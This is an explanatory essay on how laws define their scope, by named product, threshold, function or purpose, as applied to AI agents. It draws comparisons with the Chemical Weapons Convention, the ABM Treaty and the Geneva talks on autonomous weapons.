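# Regulating AI Agents by What They Can Do: Definitions by Function and by Product in Arms Control, Export Controls and AI Law

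## Ways for a law to say what it covers

Any law on a dangerous technology has to define which things or activities it covers. Weapons treaties, export controls and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) do this in several ways. Some list items by name, such as particular chemicals. Some set a threshold for, say, a missile's range or a computer chip's speed, and cover everything above it. Others describe what a thing does, however it is built, or what someone intends to do with it. The choice matters most where the technology changes quickly and where people stand to gain by staying outside the law.

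Both conditions hold for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. Lawmakers can write rules for products or for functions such as autonomous action and self-initiated tool use. It is unclear which kind of rule stays effective longer as the technology changes and companies look for loopholes. Much of the evidence comes from older regimes for weapons and exports.

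Lawyers use the term "material scope" for the part of a law that sets out what it regulates. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates two steps in writing it. One clause states the scope ("this regulation applies to AI"), and another defines the term used in that clause ("AI means ..."). A term belongs in the scope clause only if it can be defined well enough to decide cases.

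### One coding agent, four rules

Suppose a company sells a coding agent called Mender 2. When a customer gives it a bug report, Mender searches the customer's code, edits the files, runs tests and installs the corrected program on live servers. Suppose also that a legislature wants to use licensing to prevent AI agents from damaging computer systems that other people depend on. The legislature could write any of four rules.

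The simplest way for a law to say what it covers is to name the item, as in "Nobody may supply Mender 2, or any other program in the Schedule, without a licence." Everyone concerned, including the company's customers and competitors, can tell in advance whether the rule applies just by reading the list.

The legislature could instead set a performance threshold, a number above which the law covers an item: "Nobody may supply without a licence a coding program that runs on an AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations." That number, the model's training compute, is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the legislature worries about. The model's developer knows the figure, but Mender's maker may not if it rents the model from another company, and its customers almost certainly do not.

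A rule by function would read: "Nobody may supply without a licence a program that can alter software on a live computer when no person has approved the alteration." Mender's maker can tell whether this rule covers Mender, because the maker decides which commands the program may run and where it must stop for approval. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant would find this harder to tell if its customers can connect their own tools. The word "can" also creates a difficulty because it refers to a capability, which is what a system can do when somebody sets it up and prompts it to do it, and not to a propensity, which is how often the system does what it can do.

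The last rule defines what it covers by purpose: "Nobody may supply or use a program with the intention that it alter a computer without the owner's consent." People know their own intentions but have to guess at other people's. The rule covers Mender if a burglar uses it but not if an honest software firm does, even though the code is the same.

Laws can define what they cover by artifact, function or purpose, and they often combine these approaches. An artifact-based definition covers things that the law names or lists, or things with stated physical or technical features, such as compute above a threshold. A function-based definition covers anything that can do a stated thing, however it is built. A purpose-based definition depends on what someone intends to use the thing for.

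### Model, system, scaffold and agent

A law on agents also has to specify which layer of the technology it covers. The bottom layer is the AI model, a trained network stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. A language model takes in text and returns text. The AI system is the model plus the software, interface and settings through which people use it. In an agent, that software includes a scaffold, which lets the model plan, call tools, keep a memory and run in a loop.

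Mender's scaffold sends the model the fault report, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold treats that text as a command and runs it, then adds the file's contents to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches some other stopping point. In a chatbot, the same model may produce the same command, but the chatbot only shows it on a screen, and no file is affected unless the person reading it types it in.

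*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) makes this argument against eleven official and industry descriptions of agentic AI. Osmond and Jego argue that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to change a database is highly agentic. They conclude that regulators should examine the scaffold's code, the tool permissions, the standing instructions and the boundaries around the system, and that autonomy is a structural difference that does not come in levels.

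Osmond and Jego are right about the loop, and right that a firm transforms what the law is dealing with when it takes a freely available model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database. Their claim about levels goes too far. A scaffold can ask for approval before every command, only before risky ones, once a day or never, and their own proposed definition includes the phrase "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. The danger depends on the model as well as its permissions, since a stronger model with the same access to the same servers can carry out attacks that a weaker one would fail at.

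Their survey is more persuasive on how small errors of description change which systems a definition covers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, uses "agentic AI" only for systems that coordinate several agents, whereas guidance from New Zealand's business ministry requires only a program that designs its own workflow and uses tools. Mender, which runs one model in one loop, would meet the New Zealand description but not the European one. Neither text is binding, but if the European wording were law, a company could avoid it by giving all the work to a single agent. Guidance from New South Wales describes agents as adapting continuously through learning. Read strictly, that wording excludes most agents on sale, because the usual commercial agent's weights stay fixed after release and its "memory" is stored text that the scaffold feeds back to the model.

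### Covering too much, covering too little

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases the rule was not meant for, and under-inclusive if it misses cases the rule was meant for. If the aim is to prevent damage by AI agents, the function rule for Mender is over-inclusive, because it also covers ordinary automatic updaters, which have altered software on live computers for decades without anybody approving each change. The named-item rule is badly under-inclusive from the first day, because it misses every rival product until somebody amends the Schedule.

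A broad definition can cover too much. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes how New York City's council set up a task force in 2017 to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems", and a city agency objected that the definition might include spreadsheet formulas. After eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal from examining how the city used such systems to defining which ones deserved oversight. But a definition that excludes simple programs can leave out consequential ones. A definition of AI limited to complex modern systems would not have covered the algorithm that British regulators used in 2020 to derive school grades after the pandemic stopped exams. That algorithm relied on decades-old statistics, and the dispute over its biases ended in the resignation of senior officials.

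Over- and under-inclusion describe how well a definition fits at one moment. How well it lasts depends on whether it still fits after the technology changes and whether regulated parties can easily avoid it. They usually avoid it through a design-around, a change that takes a product out of the definition but keeps the value the rule was meant to restrict.

Mender's maker could avoid the list by releasing Mender 3. It could get under the threshold by switching to a model trained with slightly less compute. This would lower quality somewhat, but by less each year as training methods improved. The maker could also try to get around the function rule, which seems harder to avoid, by adding an approval box that a customer ticks once and never sees again, then arguing that a person has approved every alteration. Avoiding the purpose rule requires no redesign, because a burglar can keep quiet about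 the burglary and leave the prosecutor to prove it.

Definitions of AI itself provide some evidence on the first test, and it does not simply favour functions. The 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". O'Shaughnessy pointed out that this arguably left out systems that generate pictures or prose. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining Technologies of our Time* that after ChatGPT appeared, drafters pushed to amend definitions of this sort, and the OECD revised its own. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, did not need such a change because it covered "automated decision systems" by their effect on important decisions about people, whatever technique they used.

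Both texts describe what a system does. The OECD's drafters, however, listed kinds of output, and their list went out of date as a list of products would have. The 2019 American bill was more abstract. It provides weaker evidence on the second test because it never became law, so nobody had a reason to design around it.

### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett posted his paper in 2019 and published a revised version in 2023, after the European Commission proposed its AI Act. He starts from the requirements that EU and US law already place on any legal definition. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because the EU principle of proportionality bars measures that exceed what their aims require. It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve its aim. It must also be precise and understandable, under both the EU principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine that courts may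 strike down a law too vague to follow. As a matter of good legislative practice, it should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort to the information they usually have, and flexible enough to remain useful as technology advances.

In his judgment, definitions of "AI" fail the most important of these. A definition based on achieving goals in the world covers game-playing programs that need no regulation. Read strictly, it also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goals, even though a regulator should worry about such a car. Many definitions explain AI by comparison with human intelligence, itself a disputed idea, or replace "intelligence" with the equally difficult "goal". Others define AI as a rational agent, one that takes the best available action, so a court would have to decide how often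 a system must do so to count.

Schuett considers the objection that courts cope with vague words all the time. He replies that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He argues that the Commission's 2021 proposal supports his view, because its definition of AI was an "empty shell" and the substance was in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. The Act as adopted in 2024 has no list of techniques and defines an AI system largely as one that operates with autonomy and infers outputs from inputs.

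His alternative is to begin with the risk and define whatever causes it, which may be a technical approach ("how it is made"), an application ("what it is used for") or a capability ("what it can do"). These match artifact-based, purpose-based and function-based definitions fairly closely, though others can observe an application, while a purpose may exist only in someone's head. His example of an approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward signals, and his example of an application is facial recognition. His examples of capabilities are the ability to sense and manipulate the physical world, to make decisions without human involvement, and to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The last of these distinguishes a virtual assistant that can buy things from one that reminds its user of friends' birthdays.

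The table gives his verdicts, where "yes" means that definitions of that kind meet the requirement.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
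| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Capability is the only one of Schuett's three categories that gets a clear "yes" for flexibility, which is the best argument in the paper for function-based rules. But it fails the tests for both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Industrial robots and vending machines can both manipulate their surroundings, and nobody thinks they pose the same danger. A capability is also always a capability *of something*, so the law has to add another element before the definition identifies a risk. Schuett therefore prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on examples that people have labelled). For Mender, a combined rule might cover programs that run on a language model, can alter live software without approval, and operate in hospitals or power grids.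 This would exclude the ordinary updater, but Mender's maker could avoid the rule by escaping any one of three conditions instead of a single one, a drawback that Schuett does not discuss.

Schuett rates capabilities as precise, which seems too generous for agents. He reasons that a system either can manipulate its environment or cannot, and this is true of a vending machine. But whether a coding agent can break into a bank's network depends on the scaffold, the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts, and it may succeed only one time in forty. Nobody can determine this from the design. Yet the capabilities that worry legislators most are of this sort, and Schuett himself expects the law to rely more on capabilities if AI comes to match people across most mental work. He thinks generality itself is too vague to define, so he suggests defining capabilities that might lead to it,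 such as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. Read literally, that definition would cover any chess program that learns by playing against itself.

### The dispute over technology-neutral law

Function-based definitions belong to an older drafting tradition called technology neutrality, which Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, describes as an approach that "regulates behavior rather than technology". His example is the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed". Supporters expect such laws to last longer without amendment and to treat old and new technologies alike.

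Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, defends technology neutrality with qualifications. He holds that legislation should abstract from particular technologies enough to last, but not so much that people can't tell what it requires of them. The right level of abstraction depends on the law's goal, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room the text leaves for interpretation. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, is more wary. He points out that people who call for neutrality use the word in several different senses, and he asks whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it.

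Certainty about how to comply matters to small firms. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, a 2015 journal article, notes that a company can easily follow a rule that requires a certain component, but may not know which technology to use if the rule states only the required result. Some neutral regulations address this by giving examples of technologies that comply.

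Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* is the broadest attack on the principle among these works. Using copyright as his example, he argues that technology neutrality is often self-defeating. Linford sets out Greenberg's four complaints. First, legislators cannot predict the drawbacks of applying an old law to an unknown technology. Second, a broadly worded law leaves many cases unclear, and legislators neglect it because they assume that a neutral law needs no updating. Third, judges consider different things when they apply such a law. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying for it, yet courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the three systems differed in design. Fourth, a law that extends old duties to every newcomer favours established businesses, even if it is called neutral. Greenberg would write laws for known technologies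 and leave courts and agencies to decide whether and how those laws apply to new ones.

Linford accepts most of this account of the problem but doubts the proposed solution. He recalls the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's puzzle about whether a sign that forbids vehicles in the park keeps out ambulances. Linford argues that if many technical categories replaced the one broad word, each new device would raise the same question at the edge of several categories. That reply seems right, and it applies as much to lists of AI products as to copyright. In copyright, critics usually fear that an old law will block a useful invention, so they treat over-inclusion as the serious error. But where the law concerns nerve agents, or software that can break into a power grid, missing a case may do far more harm than requiring one unnecessary license.

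### Rules cost more to write, standards cost more to apply

The debate over neutrality confuses how general a law is with when its content is decided, which the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow treats as separate questions. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) uses "rule" more narrowly than usual, to mean a command whose content lawmakers decide before anyone acts. The content of a standard is decided afterwards, by the judge or official who applies it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) illustrates the difference with water pollution. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

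The rule takes more work to write, because somebody must first study the substances and set safe limits. The standard takes more work to apply, because each firm must do its own study or guess, and each court must repeat the inquiry. Since a rule requires the study only once, Kaplow concludes that rules suit frequent conduct and standards suit conduct so varied that no one situation comes up often. Dry cleaners should have a list of permitted ways to dispose of their fluids, but a list may be wasted work for a chemical that hardly anyone handles.

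A function-based definition can be a rule or a standard. "Can alter software on a live computer when no person has approved the alteration" is close to a rule. "Acts with significant autonomy" is a standard, and Mender's maker would learn in court what it meant. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that a law should specify in advance the features that recur across agents, such as the loop, the tool permissions and the approval step, and leave the harms, which vary from case to case, to be judged later.

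Kaplow also doubts the common belief that standards keep pace with change and rules do not. Agencies and legislatures often revise detailed tax and environmental rules, and a precedent turns part of a standard into a rule, sometimes decades after the question was widely recognized. But he makes an exception for fields where people set out to evade the law, such as tax, because detail published in advance can help them do so and some uncertainty may be worth keeping. For AI agents, this exception may matter as much as the main argument, and it conflicts directly with the demand for legal certainty on which Schuett bases his requirements.

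Several of these writers propose the same compromise, a broad and lasting statute with narrower definitions beneath it that can be revised. Koops recommends legislation on several levels with periodic review, and O'Shaughnessy wants agencies to write the precise definitions because they can change them faster. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision made this harder in the United States by ending judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Adams and colleagues overstate the ruling when they warn that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies and has to get them right in the statute. An American legislature that wants a revisable list of agent functions does, however, have to grant that power in plain words.

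## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban by purpose with lists for inspection

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, combines a broad ban with lists that can be revised, much as Koops and O'Shaughnessy recommend for technology law. Its members promise never to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article II defines those weapons without naming any chemical.

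### How Article II defines a chemical weapon

The definition begins with a function. A toxic chemical is one that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" by its chemical action on living processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. Precursors, the ingredients that react to form a toxic chemical, also count. On its own, this wording would cover many ordinary substances. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War.

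Article II then adds a condition about purpose, under which toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". People may use them for peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine, and for protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks. Armed forces may use them for purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, as with a poisonous rocket fuel. Police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control.

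The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so stating a permitted purpose is not enough. A waterworks that holds a month's supply of chlorine meets this condition, but a militia that holds the same amount and has no water to treat does not, even if its commander says the chlorine is for hygiene. A defence laboratory can justify a few grams of nerve agent for testing masks, but not five tonnes. Lawyers call this combined test of purpose, type and quantity the general purpose criterion.

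Article II treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, whereas the purpose rule imagined for the coding agent Mender required a prosecutor to prove that a burglar meant harm. The size and nature of the stock are evidence of whether the holder's purpose is genuine. The definition also covers shells and other devices designed to release toxic chemicals. The parts count "together or separately", so a state cannot avoid the definition by storing empty shells apart from the chemical.

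### What the schedules are for

The Convention also lists chemicals to guide inspections. The three schedules in its *Annex on Chemicals* determine which chemicals governments must report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body in The Hague, and which plants its inspectors examine most closely. The annex states that these schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

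Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or readily could be, and that have little or no permitted use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but are not made in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, another First World War gas that is now used to make plastics. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only within tight limits and under systematic inspection. For Schedules 2 and 3, they report data and accept inspections of some plants. According to guidance from the NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, the quantity that triggers inspection is generally ten times the quantity that triggers a declaration.

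The 2024 edition of the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules. A state must still declare any chemical weapons it owns, even if they use unlisted chemicals, and inspectors can visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

The definitions depend partly on the lists. For instance, a chemical on any schedule cannot count as a riot control agent. A plant can count as a weapons production facility if it makes a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other potential weapon chemical with no permitted use above one tonne a year. For unlisted chemicals, that figure gives inspectors something to measure when they can't establish intent.

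### The same criterion without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar criterion but no lists. Its Article I bans biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The test for agents is whether a stock has a peaceful justification, and the clause does not mention the holder's intention. The ban applies to an organism designed in 2026 on the same terms as to anthrax.

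But no international body inspects laboratories to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Quantities are also poorer evidence here than for chemicals, because vaccine research needs live microbes, and a small sample kept for research can multiply into a stock that is hard to justify.

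Governments have sometimes improvised, as in 2018, when outsiders made a confidence-building visit to a laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, that Russia had accused of breaching the treaty. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle (2022) suggests that similar visits might also help with disputes over chemical weapons.

### Novichok and the limits of a list

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists reportedly developed during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed one person. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes the poison as "a toxic chemical that is unscheduled".

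The treaty still prohibited its use, even though it was not on the schedules, because it was a toxic chemical and poisoning a man and his daughter is not a permitted purpose. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Britain also accused Russia of failing for many years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. That accusation also depended on the purpose criterion, since no schedule named the chemicals. Russia denied all involvement.

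The OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011, but published accounts disagreed about their structure and contained no data that anyone could verify. Governments that knew more had a reason to keep quiet, because publishing a nerve agent's structure may help others make it. A list of weapon chemicals will therefore tend to lag behind secret programmes, where coverage matters most.

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of molecules to Schedule 1. The molecules in each family share a skeleton with four positions for side chains of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle calculates that such a family contains about 300 billion molecules, leaving out those with ring-shaped chains. There are 879 possible chains. Two of the positions can hold any of them or a hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options each. The other two positions are on the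 same nitrogen atom, so their order does not matter, and they allow 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. The total is therefore 880 × 880 × 386,760.

Russia objected that some of these molecules might not be very toxic. It proposed a much narrower version of the two families, with only one or two carbon atoms at each position, which covered seven molecules. It also added three other groups. Academic chemists doubted that either proposal covered enough kinds of agent. The American, Canadian and Dutch entries may therefore have been both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, even though they were far more abstract than a list of names.

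Member states adopted both proposals in November 2019, after the OPCW's director-general found that one group of compounds did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1 and Russia dropped it. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, twenty-seven months after the Salisbury attack, and brought the new entries under the treaty's strictest rules on declaration and inspection. By the end of 2023, states had declared 84 of the newly listed chemicals.

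In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another agent of the same group. The OPCW found that it combined structural features of two of the new entries but fell under neither. Nobody has established whether the poisoners chose this variant to stay off the list. If they did, they escaped the duties that come with listing but not the ban. The main advantage of keeping the ban separate from the list is that a new variant can't escape the treaty altogether, as it could if the treaty consisted only of lists.

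### Proving purpose before anyone uses the weapon

In the Skripal and Navalny cases, the poisoning revealed the purpose, and the remaining dispute was over who did it. Purpose is much harder to establish earlier, while a chemical is still in storage. Kelle asks how an official is supposed to know that somebody intends to use a particular substance as a weapon. Even matching a molecule to a family on the schedules, which is straightforward for a chemist, is impractical for many of the people who carry out the treaty's rules. Export rules that depend on end use have the same problem of evidence.

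Quantity helps most with war between states, the danger that negotiators had in mind in the 1980s. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which require plants, tanks and filling machines that inspectors can find, but an assassin needs very little, perhaps no more than a defence laboratory may lawfully hold for research.

Enforcement then depends on governments. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia about the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address the questions, and 55 states repeated the request that November. When Kelle was writing, they had not demanded a challenge inspection, the treaty's procedure for sending inspectors to a site that another member suspects. Kelle doubts that an inspection could have produced more than circumstantial evidence of who was responsible, and expects it would have divided the members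 further.

Kelle recommends that members reaffirm the criterion and make clear that it extends beyond war between states. Article I already seems clear on this, since it applies "under any circumstances". A declaration might have some political value, but it would not provide the missing evidence.

### Nerve-acting drugs and the exception for police

Law enforcement is the permitted purpose most open to abuse. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of drugs that act on the central nervous system. According to an American statement in the Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, 129 hostages died. Ending a hostage-taking would ordinarily count as law enforcement, so a state could develop an incapacitating weapon and call it police equipment. The United States said it had long suspected some countries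 of doing so.

On 1 December 2021 the treaty's members voted 85 to 10 to narrow the exception for law enforcement. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) treats aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system as "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes", based on the treaty's requirement that the types and quantities of chemicals match the purpose. Doctors can use an opioid such as fentanyl safely under controlled conditions, but as an aerosol it can have a very low safety margin, because it spreads unevenly, people react differently and the police need it to work fast. The members did not have to amend the treaty or list any drug to do this.

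Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS that the decision does not specify which chemicals it bans. Russia had already asked for agreed definitions in 2020, in a paper that Dando (2020) quotes. Shulgin also said that "about 10,000 such substances" have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. That number matters less than he suggests, because the decision covers only the use of aerosols in law enforcement (OPCW, 2021) and so does not affect hospitals or farms.

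The complaint about definitions is stronger at the boundary with tear gas. The decision distinguishes nerve-acting chemicals from riot control agents by whether they act "primarily" on the central nervous system, which is a matter of degree. A state that voted against the decision could also keep its own interpretation of the exception. Shulgin predicted that the decision would have no practical consequences.

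### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the word "currently"

The Chemical Weapons Convention states explicitly how its lists relate to its definition. The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, did not, and a serious dispute followed. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's long-range missiles. Like later proposals on autonomous weapons, it defined a weapon by the act it performs. An ABM system was "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". The same sentence continued "currently consisting of" and listed three components: interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

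Article III allowed each side to deploy those components only in small numbers around two sites. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying any ABM system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The negotiators also tried to provide for new inventions. Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) attached to the treaty, concerned future systems "based on other physical principles" with components "capable of substituting for" the three listed. Specific limits on such systems would be "subject to discussion" and agreement between the parties.

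President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative began in 1983 and included research on lasers and other weapons that might shoot down missiles from space. On 6 October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, argued on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed not only research but also development and testing when they involved new physical concepts, according to a note to a memorandum by Nitze (1985), an arms control adviser to Reagan.

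Supporters of this broad reading took "currently consisting of" as a limit on the definition. If an ABM system meant only interceptors, launchers and radars, Article V did not apply to a laser in orbit. Only Statement D applied, and it restricted deployment without mentioning development or testing. They also argued that Statement D would have been unnecessary if Article II already covered future systems.

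On the narrow reading, "currently" meant that the list only described ABM systems as they were in 1972, and the treaty defined an ABM system by its function. A laser built to destroy missiles in flight was therefore an ABM system, and Article V banned even testing one in space. Statement D still had a use because it covered new kinds of systems at fixed sites on land, which Article V did not ban states from developing.

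The narrow reading has better support. In its covering letter sending the treaty to President Nixon, the US State Department (1972) wrote that Article II defined an ABM system "in terms of its function", which the broad reading denies. On new kinds of system, however, the department mentioned only a ban on deployment, which supporters of the broad reading could quote. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record of the Senate's ratification debate and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, found "beyond a reasonable doubt" that senators had understood they were approving a ban on developing such weapons. Nunn accused Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, of leaving out key testimony.

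Reagan never fully resolved the question. In October 1985 a presidential directive, *NSDD 192*, called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrow one, which made the exact boundary "moot" for the time being. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987) record that in February 1987 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged Reagan to switch to the broad reading because the narrow one had become too costly. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

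In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Paul Nitze and John Rhinelander, two of the treaty's negotiators, agree that the dispute missed the main issue, which was what counted as a component. A laser too weak to destroy a missile is not "capable of substituting for" an interceptor, so a government could test a series of weak lasers and claim each time that the treaty did not apply. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described this argument and replied that, on a stricter reading, many of the planned tests did involve components with ABM capabilities.

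The negotiators had partly solved this problem for the missiles and radars of 1972 by tying the definition to events that the other side could observe. A missile "tested in an ABM mode" counted as an ABM interceptor whatever its owner called it. The United States considered a flight test against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile to be one such test. The negotiators had also restricted large radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million.

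Nitze had discussed a similar method for new technologies with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov. The method was to list the technologies, such as lasers and particle beams, and set a threshold for each, above which a device would count as a component. That would have turned the treaty's definition by function back into a list of artifacts with thresholds. The two governments never agreed on the thresholds, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

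## Autonomous weapons: defining a weapon by the act it performs

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon describes an act, as the ABM Treaty's definition of an anti-missile system did. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It can be a gun, a missile or a drone, and it can run any software. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014. The verbs "select" and "engage" have remained in use through more than a decade of rapid change in AI, but they also describe weapons that navies have used since the 1970s.

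### Where "select and engage" comes from

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), covers a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator is a person who operates the weapon or the vehicle that carries it.

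The directive separately defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition depends on how the weapon is meant to be used, whereas the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do. A missile intended for one tank but able to lock on to another seems to fit both definitions.

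The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words, as weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". In 2014 it introduced the term "critical functions" to explain why a definition should single out these acts. Choosing and attacking targets raises legal and ethical concerns that are mostly absent from the navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis that modern weapons also automate.

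The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines, through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so a few states can block a text. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. The table shows how its verbs changed.

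| Date | Acts the system performs without a human | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Identify, select *or* engage | One act is enough |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | May include systems that only advise |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Engagement plus one other act |
| May 2025 | Select and engage | Identification counts as part of selection |
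| December 2025, June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | All three acts |
| September 2026 | Identify, select and engage in a way that results in loss of life | All three acts and the ability to kill |

When a definition joins its verbs with "and", a weapon must meet every condition, so each added verb can exclude more weapons. Many delegations preferred the two-verb version of May 2025 because they thought it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate stages of targeting, and that merging them made it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from ordinary ones. The ICRC, which had earlier treated identification as part of selection, proposed restoring "identify" and defining it. The chair restored the word in December 2025 but left out the definition.

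The last rolling text, dated 5 June 2026, which Sari also quotes, describes a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated" components that can perform all three acts "without intervention by a human operating the system". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Sari's blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the report, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and the engagement must be one that "results in loss of life".

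Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch put the group's understanding of paragraph 25 on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the paragraph depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach with its general purpose criterion.

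### What counts as engaging, selecting and intervening

"Engage" has caused the least trouble. The ICRC's 2015 definition explained it as attacking, which includes intercepting, neutralising, damaging or destroying a target. Every draft since November 2024 has required this act, which greatly narrows coverage by leaving out software that only recommends targets. Israel's Habsora system, for instance, reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets in Gaza, but people order the strikes. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the rolling text would not cover such decision-support systems. The words "or support the accomplishment of these tasks" might have covered them, but were dropped in November 2024.

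States also disagreed about whether the definition should require a weapon to be lethal. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, some argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects. The final wording keeps the reference to loss of life, but in den Bosch explained that "is capable of" also applies to that phrase. A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when its users aim it at an empty radar station.

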